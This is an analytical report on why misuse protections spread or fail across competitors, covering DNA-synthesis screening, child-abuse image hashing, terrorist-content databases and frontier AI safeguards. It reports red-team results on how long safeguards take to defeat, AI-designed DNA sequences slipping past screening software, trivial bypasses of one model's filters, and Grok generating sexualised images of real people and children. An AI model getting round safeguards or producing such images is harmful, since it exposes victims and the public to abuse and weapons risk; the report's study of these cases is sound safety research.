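Some suppliers still do not screen orders, even though screening costs little on average. IFP points out that nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and that investigators would struggle to trace one to the company that sold the material. Screening mostly benefits strangers, so suppliers are tempted to free-ride, and those that screen lose business to those that do not. Jason Gammack, who runs the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, wants enforceable rules for this reason, though he writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that "companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them".

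### Did suppliers refuse dangerous orders?

In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that suppliers widely followed the voluntary US guidance. But in May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of those companies belonged to the IGSC.

The IGSC called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC said the suppliers knew the orders were connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer. The objection is fair because a customer check is supposed to let real scientists through. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the same companies would treat a stranger.

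IFP reports that several unpublished studies also found screening across the industry inadequate. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and the essay's writers helped with one of the studies and work for a charity that funds better screening. But the studies' conclusion fits Kane and Parker's interviews at 18 companies, where screening methods and sensitivity varied even though IGSC members were over-represented in the sample. Suppliers have therefore converged more in having a screening procedure than in how well it works.

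Cooperation has helped with at least one weakness in screening. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two rival suppliers showed that AI-designed sequences could get past some screening software. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the software caught 97% of the dangerous sequences.

### From guidance to conditions on buyers

The US government has tried to get suppliers to screen by setting rules for their customers. A framework issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened. President Trump cancelled the framework that May and ordered a replacement by August, but the government did not issue it until 5 November 2026.

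The new policy is much stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA or RNA building blocks with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked. The policy also obliges them to confirm who their customers are, to report any order that the software flags, and to store their records for eight years or longer. Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

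Berman cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal money, which makes the rule hard for most large suppliers to ignore. Even the cancelled framework had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to the US market to spread screening this way without a treaty.

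A supplier that sells only to private buyers can still skip the checks. The biologist Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the institute would get enough money for it, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. In July 2026 no country explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers. Bills in the US Congress, a proposed EU law and a New Zealand bill would require it. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024.

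In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined scientists in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening mandatory. AI developers have an interest in this because a person who got dangerous advice from a chatbot would usually still need to buy DNA.

### Fingerprints for child-abuse images

Online platforms had an easier decision about images of child sexual abuse, because the images are illegal and have no legitimate customers. But the images were hard to find among millions of ordinary photographs. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a string of numbers, or fingerprint, that barely changes when the picture is resized or its colours are slightly altered. Platforms can therefore compare each upload with the fingerprints of known abuse images without sharing the images themselves.

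Microsoft gave PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011 and Twitter in 2013, while Google had built its own matching system. In 2015 Microsoft began offering a free online version that small companies could use without running the software themselves.

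American law requires platforms to report abuse images they know about, but not to look for them. In 2024, Congress raised the maximum fine for failing to report to $1 million. A company that scans its users' files therefore takes on a legal duty each time it finds such an image, a duty that a company that doesn't scan mostly avoids.

Companies differ widely in how many reports they send to NCMEC. In 2023 it received about 36 million, including about 17.8 million from Facebook, 11.4 million from Instagram, about 1.5 million from Google and 267 from Apple. A company may send more reports because its platform has more abuse or because it searches harder, so the figures do not rank companies by safety. Apple's number is so low mainly because the company does not scan photos stored in iCloud.

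### What encryption changed

Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the platform cannot check its contents against a list. Meta made this the default for personal chats on Messenger from December 2023. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, and the drop from 2023 was partly due to a new way of combining reports about the same incident. Those reports covered 29.2 million incidents, which was still about 7 million fewer than the year before, and Meta accounted for most of the decline.

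Platforms can still detect some misuse when messages are encrypted. WhatsApp encrypts its messages but sent more than a million reports in 2023, because it can check profile pictures and act on complaints from users. Apple planned in 2021 to go further by checking photos on users' phones before they reached iCloud. Privacy experts warned that governments could demand that Apple search for other material the same way, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

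Meta and Apple had reason to limit scanning even without a careless rival. Many customers want privacy, and encryption protects them from hackers and hostile governments. Companies may limit a misuse protection when it conflicts with another safeguard that customers value more.

### Sharing fingerprints of terrorist material

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist images and videos in December 2016, and in 2017 they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). European governments were threatening platforms with fines at the time. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, including 1.2 million it blocked during upload. The companies then turned the forum into an independent organisation with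 its own staff.

GIFCT had around thirty members by the mid-2020s. Telegram, which extremist groups have used heavily, did not join. A member that finds a match in GIFCT's database decides for itself what to do, partly because a news report may contain the same clip as a recruitment video, and because governments and companies disagree about who counts as a terrorist. GIFCT publishes totals for the database, but no figures that would let an outsider compare what each member removes. Since 2022, the EU has required platforms to delete terrorist material within an hour of an official order, but this duty does not require them to search for it.

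### Why some schemes spread further

| | DNA orders | Child-abuse images | Terrorist material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a match | High: staff must investigate the customer | Low: almost no legitimate uses | Medium: staff must judge the context |
| Shared tool | Database for members, free software for all | Free software and shared lists | Database for members |
| Legal duty to search | None, but a condition on US grants from 2027 | None in the US, but a duty to report | None in the EU, but a duty to remove on order |
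| Public figures for each company | None | Yearly | None |
| Number of rivals | About 200 | A few giants and many small platforms | A few giants and many small platforms |

What a company loses by acting on a match seems to explain adoption best. Running the software is cheap in all three cases. A platform that finds a known abuse image loses only a customer it doesn't want, and most of the largest platforms were scanning within a few years although no American law required it. A DNA supplier must investigate a match, which may cost as much as the order, and most suppliers have not joined the consortium. Apple also fits this explanation. Although it had access to the same tools as Google and faced the same law, scanning threatened its reputation for privacy.

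A shared tool helps by lowering the cost of screening, but free DNA screening software has not led every supplier to screen. Published figures for each company explain little about why platforms adopted scanning, since NCMEC began releasing them only around 2020, after the main platforms had adopted it. The figures also did not lead Apple to scan iCloud. For DNA, publicity could do harm. The US health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and IFP warns that such lists show people who intend misuse which suppliers to avoid.

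However, three cases are too few to separate five possible causes. Handling a match costs the most in the DNA industry, but the industry also has many small suppliers, and either could explain its low membership. The two platform schemes are hardly independent, because Facebook, Google and Microsoft took part in both. Adoption is also measured differently across the cases, by membership in one and by reports in another.

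The new American policy may provide a better test because it will change the rules for only some buyers. If suppliers to federally funded laboratories improve their screening after October 2027 and suppliers with only private customers do not, the grant condition will probably be the reason, since the software and its cost will be much the same for both.

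## Which protections against AI misuse have spread, and which have not?

The histories of chemical plants, car brakes and DNA screening suggest a rule of thumb for AI. A protection should spread to nearly every competitor if it costs a company less than the company gains by having it or loses by going without it, and if outsiders can notice when it is missing. If it costs more than that, a few leaders may adopt it, but most rivals will not, and the leaders will be tempted to loosen it where nobody can see.

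The table applies this rule to seven protections. Cost includes both money and user annoyance. The ratings are rough judgements, made easier by hindsight. The counts in the last column refer to the nine developers in the AI Safety Index.

| Protection | Private gain | Cost | Easy to see? | Can outsiders test it? | Law | Forecast | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks on sexual images of real people and of children | High | Low | Yes | Yes, any user can | Strong | Nearly everyone, early | Large Western rivals early; xAI from January 2026, with gaps |
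| Marks on generated images | Small | Low | Partly | Partly | Binding in China | Most | Six of nine |
| Marks on generated text | None | Low in money, unpopular with users | No | Rarely | Binding in China | Only where required | Google and three Chinese developers |
| Filters against help with biological and chemical weapons | Small | Medium | No | Experts can | Indirect | A few leaders, slowly | Three leaders within nine months; little sign of them at four others |
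| Limited access to strong hacking abilities | Medium | High | Yes | Yes | Occasional US orders | A few leaders | Anthropic from April 2026, OpenAI from September 2026 |
| Keeping the best model's weights private | High | Low | Yes | Yes | None | Everyone who mainly sells access | Six of nine |
| Published weights that resist retraining | None | High | No | Yes | None | Nobody | Nobody |

Blocks on sexual images are the protection most likely to spread because anyone can test one by typing a request, and a single failure can make the news. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including fakes made with AI.

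Weapons filters are nearly the opposite, because they mainly protect people other than the user, and only a specialist can tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one. The laws in California and Europe only indirectly pressure developers to adopt them.

Protection against retraining depends on whether a company publishes its model's weights. A company that keeps them private prevents outsiders from retraining the model to remove its safeguards, and it would guard the weights anyway because they are what it sells. A company that publishes its weights would need safeguards that survive retraining, and researchers have no reliable way to build those yet.

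### What nine developers had in place

Much of the record comes from the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for its July 2026 index.

| Developer | Dangerous virology questions answered | Reward for outsiders who find flaws | Marks on images | Weights of its best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | Up to $35,000 for beating its biology filters | None found | Private |
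| OpenAI | 84% | $25,000 for beating its biology safeguards | Label in the file | Private |
| Google DeepMind | 99.5% | Up to $20,000 for listed AI flaws | Hidden watermark | Private |
| Meta | No figure | Privacy and security flaws only | Visible label and hidden watermark | Private |
| xAI | 44% | Excludes the model's behaviour | None found | Private |
| Alibaba Cloud | 99.5% | None found | Required by law | Private |
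| Z.ai | 98% | None found | Required by law | Published |
| DeepSeek | 100% | None found | Required by law | Published |
| Mistral | 100% | None found | None found | Published |

The virology figures come from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which asked models available in May 2026 expert-level questions. Specialists had identified the questions a model should refuse because the answers could help someone do harm. The Future of Life Institute calls the figure a refusal rate but treats a lower one as better, so it must be the share of questions the model answered.

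Anthropic turned on its stricter weapons filters in May 2025. OpenAI followed in July with extra safeguards on ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company applied them because it was treating the product as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence of the danger. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had protections against helping users with weapons or hacking, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro model card*.

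That makes Google's 99.5% the oddest figure in the table, because it describes the same model. The testers may have reached Gemini by a route with lighter filters. Google may also allow more of these questions, since virologists ask many of them for good reasons. In August 2026, Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card that it had recently strengthened its protections against severe risks.

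OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, gives the most detailed public account of such a filter. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast program then checks whether conversations touch on biology, chemistry or hacking, and passes any that do to a second model, which judges the danger and can block the answer. OpenAI may restrict or close accounts that keep making dangerous requests, and it gives vetted life-science organisations wider access.

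Anthropic admitted that the filters on Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026, were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. When a filter is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which cut these substitutions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic attributes the drop to fewer false alarms, which probably explains most of it, but outsiders cannot see whether any dangerous questions now get through too.

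### Who may use the strongest hacking tools

Two developers have kept a model's best hacking abilities from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then to about 40 more organisations. By June, 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), which also reports that a group of outsiders gained access to the model without permission.

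In June, Anthropic (2026) released its next model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a restricted group, and Fable 5 went to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and hacking. The US Commerce Department still ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security. The government later put similar restrictions on an OpenAI model, so limited access is no longer purely voluntary.

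OpenAI took the same approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" hacking threshold in its framework. The public version completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a software flaw. The model completed 92% for vetted security staff, because defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Even for those users, it fully helped with only 3.5% of a separate set of more open-ended hacking requests.

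Other developers have done less. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), but this shows agreement only in writing. In April, xAI reported in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that it had tested the model for hacking ability. Companies with less capable models have less reason to restrict them, so some of the gap reflects what the models can do rather than how much the companies care about misuse.

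The restrictions have also begun to ease. Fable 5.1, a later version of Anthropic's public model, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 at hacking on the company's own tests, yet it allows some searching for software flaws that Fable 5 blocked. This helps defenders, who do much of that work. It also fits the forecast for a protection that reduces sales.

### Marks on images and text

Marks that identify AI-generated content have spread further for images than for text. OpenAI attaches a label to the image file, which people can remove by accident or on purpose. Google hides a pattern in the picture itself. Meta uses both a visible label and a hidden mark. The Future of Life Institute found no marking at Anthropic, xAI or Mistral, though Anthropic has few images to mark because its models mainly produce text.

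China requires AI providers to put a clear label on generated text, images, audio or video that could mislead people, and to add hidden data to the file that identifies the company. The government has acted against companies that did not comply. The European Union and California have also passed laws on marking AI-generated content, so marking may not stay voluntary for long.

Google is the only Western developer in the index that marks text. OpenAI developed a method but has not used it, arguing that people could defeat it and that it might stigmatise those who write in a second language. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hesitate. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that nearly a third of ChatGPT users said in an OpenAI survey that they would use it less if it marked its text and a rival did not. Developers in the five-developer example face the same problem.

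Outsiders can rarely check the marks. Google has a detector, but in mid-2026 only journalists, media professionals and researchers approved from a waiting list could use it. Anyone else who suspected that a picture came from a Google model had to ask one of them.

### How hard is it to get past a safeguard?

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests safeguards by having specialists try to defeat them for a whole category of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Davies compared how long this took.

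| Comparison | Weaker safeguard | Stronger safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model: other harms, then biological weapons | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The last row may be the most important because it shows that a developer can protect one narrow area thirty times better than the rest of the same model. A single "safety" score would hide that difference. Davies attributes the gains to deliberate spending on safeguards, since greater capability alone made models only slightly harder to defeat. That supports a medium rating for cost, because developers have to pay for this protection rather than getting it automatically as models improve.

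Davies calls hours a rough measure, and his team has defeated every model it tested. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The hours may also fall, because UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated attacks that work even on the best-defended systems.

Only some companies invite outside testing. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which let UK AISI look for weaknesses and then fixed some of them. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

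A company's own tests can show more progress than outside tests do. OpenAI tried a fixed set of biology attacks on its models with the separate filters switched off. Astra refused 97% of the "high risk" attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 6%. But OpenAI had designed the attacks to defeat earlier models, which explains most of the jump. SecureBio, an outside group, tested both models with safeguards on. Sol refused 66% of dangerous biology requests and Astra refused 83%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95%.

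Outside tests can disagree too. F5, which sells security products, scores how well models resist manipulation. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93, one of Alibaba's Qwen models 81 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 47, according to F5's *Chinese open-weight AI models*. The same month, US government testers using other attacks thought GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than the other Chinese open-weight models they had tried. Testers have not agreed on a standard test, so outside testing is less informative for AI safeguards than for car brakes.

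### Why open-weight models are a special case

Those government testers work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai published it on 16 June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

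CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai runs on its service, while the American models had their filters on, so the comparison is not quite even. But someone planning to misuse GLM-5.2 could also run it that way. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easy misuse would be, because it tested only prompts and did not alter the weights to remove the refusals.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then published the weights anyway. In Moonshot's defence, Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed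 an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with their 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Developers have serious reasons to publish model weights. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that customers want to adapt models to their needs, keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. He added that models become safer when many people examine them, and that giving models away cost Meta little because its business did not depend on selling access to them. A free model also helps a newcomer win users and attract researchers quickly. The Future of Life Institute itself gives developers credit under privacy for publishing weights, because a hospital or law firm can then run the model without sending records to anyone.

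Zuckerberg's point about income helps to explain which companies now publish their models' weights. Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark, its main 2026 model, private, and Alibaba did the same with its best Qwen model, though both had published the weights of many earlier or smaller models. Misuse may have had little to do with either decision. A company that has spent heavily on a leading model and wants to charge for it has a reason to keep the weights private, and protection against retraining is a side effect.

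Several other companies publish the weights of their weaker models but not their stronger ones. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as harmful as possible and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 UK AISI found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and did little damage to their other abilities, but that a determined user might undo it with further training. Developers face little legal pressure to take this approach. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, by CAISI's figures, far below the $500 million at which California's main duties begin.

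### How xAI came to block sexual images

Protection against sexual images of real people is the clearest case of one developer adopting a safeguard late. By 2025 the large Western image generators refused to make such images, at least when asked plainly. Microsoft tightened its tool in January 2024, after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, reportedly made with it, spread on X. In April 2024 ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI but not xAI, promised to build protections against child sexual abuse images into their models.

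xAI did have a policy. In September 2025 it listed child sexual abuse material first among the requests that its Grok chatbot should refuse, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The list included weapons, hacking and drugs but not sexual images of adults. A month earlier the company had launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content.

In late December 2025, X, which belongs to xAI, let users edit any picture posted on the network by using Grok. People began asking it to undress women in photographs, and it often did so publicly, under the original post. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

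On 9 January 2026, the company first responded by limiting image-making on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate Grok app without paying. The British government called this response insulting to victims, while Elon Musk said that critics wanted an excuse for censorship. Over the next three days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation. On 14 January, California's attorney general also announced an investigation. The same day, X said that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid, and that it would block people from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

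Regulators probably influenced xAI more than concern for its reputation did. About two weeks of bad publicity had produced only a paywall, and the real change came within days of the blocks and investigations. xAI also promised to block some images only where they are illegal, and a company worried mainly about its reputation would have less reason to limit the block to those places. But press coverage was growing at the same time and helped bring in the regulators, so the two causes are hard to separate.

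The change was also incomplete. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters sent Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it still produced sexualised versions in most cases, even when the reporters said the person had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same requests. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January.

### Where the forecast failed

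The forecast ranked sexual-image blocks first, but xAI had no effective one until governments stepped in. The forecast wrongly assumed that every company would gain equally from the same protection. Most developers lose little by refusing such images, but xAI was selling a chatbot with fewer limits than its rivals', so a block removed part of the product's appeal. The law was also strong on paper, but until January nobody had used it against a large AI developer over such images.

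Weapons filters spread faster among the leading developers than one would expect from how little they benefit the companies themselves. OpenAI added its filters two months after Anthropic, too soon to have built them in response. Both companies had already written down what they would do when a model approached a certain level of danger, and their models approached it at about the same time. These written commitments seem to have led to action, a better result than the chemical industry's experience would suggest.

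The forecast for image marking was accurate about the number of developers but less accurate about their reasons. Three of the six developers that mark images are Chinese and are required to do so. Among Western companies that offer image generation, OpenAI, Google and Meta mark their images, while the Future of Life Institute found no marking at xAI or Mistral, although marking is cheap.

A company's overall grade was a poor guide to any single protection. xAI, which got a failing grade, answered 44% of the dangerous virology questions, almost the same share as Anthropic, which got the best grade. Google, in third place overall, answered nearly all of them. One benchmark is limited evidence, and the testers may not have seen every filter, but the gap between Google and the other two is too wide to be explained by chance.

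## If one developer leaves a gap, do the others' protections still help?

Someone blocked by one developer's filter can take the same request to a rival. Criminologists call this kind of move displacement. The more often it happens, the less one developer's safeguard achieves relative to the trouble it causes honest users.

One view is that protection is only as good as the least protected capable model, so a company that filters when its competitors don't annoys its customers and adds almost no safety. Saxe takes roughly this view of hacking in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Criminals can run a downloaded model privately and use it at many stages of an attack, so it worries Saxe more than a stronger model that few people can reach. The opposing view is that every obstacle stops some misusers and delays others, and that their attempts leave traces, such as account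 records, that help a developer ban people and improve its filter.

### An example with five models

Suppose people make 100 attempts at misuse, spread evenly over five equally able models. Four models have a filter that stops 90% of attempts, and the fifth has none. Of the 80 attempts on the protected models, 8 succeed and 72 fail. All 20 attempts on the unprotected model succeed. If 30% of the blocked people give up and the rest move to the unprotected model, about 50 more succeed, for a total of about 78. If all five models had the filter and nobody retried, 10 would succeed.

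The comparison slightly overstates the fifth filter's effect because it allows retries in one case and not in the other. If all five models have filters, blocked people try one model after another, and 30% give up after each refusal, about 24 attempts succeed, assuming each filter stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. The first four filters together then stop about 22 attempts, or about 5 each, and the fifth stops another 54.

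The unprotected model may also be less capable than the others. The table shows how many of the 100 attempts succeed when four models have filters.

| Blocked people who give up | Every attempt on the unprotected model succeeds | Half succeed | None succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 54 | 8 |
| 30% | 78 | 43 | 8 |
| 60% | 57 | 32 | 8 |
| All | 28 | 18 | 8 |

The table assumes that people who fail on the weaker model do not go on to a better one. If the unprotected model is less capable, so that only half the attempts on it succeed, the total falls from 78 to 43. If it were equally capable, about 80% of blocked people would have to give up to produce the same drop.

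### Do blocked people give up?

Most research on displacement concerns ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit, such as better locks. They found that displacement was the exception, and that when it happened it was usually smaller than the gain. Sometimes crime also fell in nearby places without added protection. According to the POP Center, which publishes guides to policing, evaluators saw displacement in 26% of the cases where they looked for it. They saw offenders switch to a different method, the closest match to switching AI models, in 22%.

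These percentages count cases in which some displacement appeared, not offenders who moved, so they cannot be used directly in the example. A closer measure comes from a 1984 study by Bennett and Wright, in which 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another target if something stopped them. If blocked AI users did the same, about 59 of the 100 attempts would succeed. AI users probably switch more often than burglars, because they only have to open another website, while a burglar has to find another house and learn its risks.

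People who try to buy dangerous goods are a better comparison. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* notes that most criminal offenders get their guns from people they know or on the illicit market. A shop's refusal leaves both sources open, but refusals still seem to do some good. In 2001 Garen Wintemute and colleagues compared two similar groups of Californians with convictions for violent misdemeanours. Those who had bought a handgun were roughly 30% more likely to be arrested later for a gun or violent crime than those whose purchase the state had refused under a new law.

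Drug makers adapted more fully. In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's purity fell from 90% to 20% and that related hospital admissions halved. But people with money at stake found new suppliers. The price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other effects had faded after 18 months.

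The Grok episode of January 2026 is some evidence that convenience matters for AI too. Apps that make fake nude pictures had existed for years, yet many people who used the tool on X had apparently not bothered to look for them. But novelty and a public audience were also part of the attraction, and nobody knows how many users would have gone elsewhere if Grok had refused. Even when a developer does block a request, it can't see where the user goes next.

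### How far behind are the models without protection?

Blocked users are most likely to turn to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that scored as well and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the research group Epoch AI both did this with a general index of ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

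Government testers have also compared models directly, in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for the lag in hacking.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
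| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones, possibly because developers train their models, on purpose or not, on material that resembles the public tests. It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an overall gap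 of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

A model's average lag behind the best models can hide complete failure on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. The most serious attacks let an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. With their safeguards off, the best closed models built such attacks for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 built none.

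Switching to open-weight models may save money on tasks they can do. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far.

These figures all compare open models with closed ones, but a closed model's protections can also have gaps. In the virology test, Google's leading model answered nearly every dangerous question. If ordinary users get the same answers, someone Anthropic blocks from misusing its model faces no lag in that subject.

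### What a head start is worth

By restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders a head start on attackers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 appeared. They report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

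Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restraint worked. Barry's figure suggests a longer head start, because if GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind in August, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both estimates could be right, since Barry's index covers hacking in general while Anthropic focused on the ability to build complete attacks. Z.ai itself saw some value in delay. It held back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

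Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the restriction mattered so much. He had argued that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, attacks would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of great harm. Then, in October, a run of critical flaws came to light in widely used software, including PHP. Lambert still largely holds his view, but he is now nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word. His best argument is that an attacker needs more than a flaw. Someone attacking through a browser, for example, must also get victims to visit a malicious page.

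Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the repair. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model used the repairs to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A head start for defenders therefore helps most if software makers also shorten the time between publishing a repair and installing it.

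### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer that wants to drop a filter can point to what people can already get elsewhere. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds, given what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method on this idea for judging open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

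1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was too weak to measure the added risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

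It makes sense to compare a model with what people can already find elsewhere, because a filter that hides what any library holds protects nobody. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes early studies in which people using chatbots from 2023 found information on biological weapons about as often as people with only the internet. But the comparison can go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that users can retrain a published model, so a test on release day does not show how much harm it will do later.

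A more serious objection is that each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Suppose each new model lets 2 more misuse attempts in 100 succeed, and every company ignores any increase below 3 in 100. After ten releases, 20 more attempts in 100 succeed, and no company has broken its own rule. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and argues that companies or regulators need a stable limit on tolerable risk before they measure small increases.

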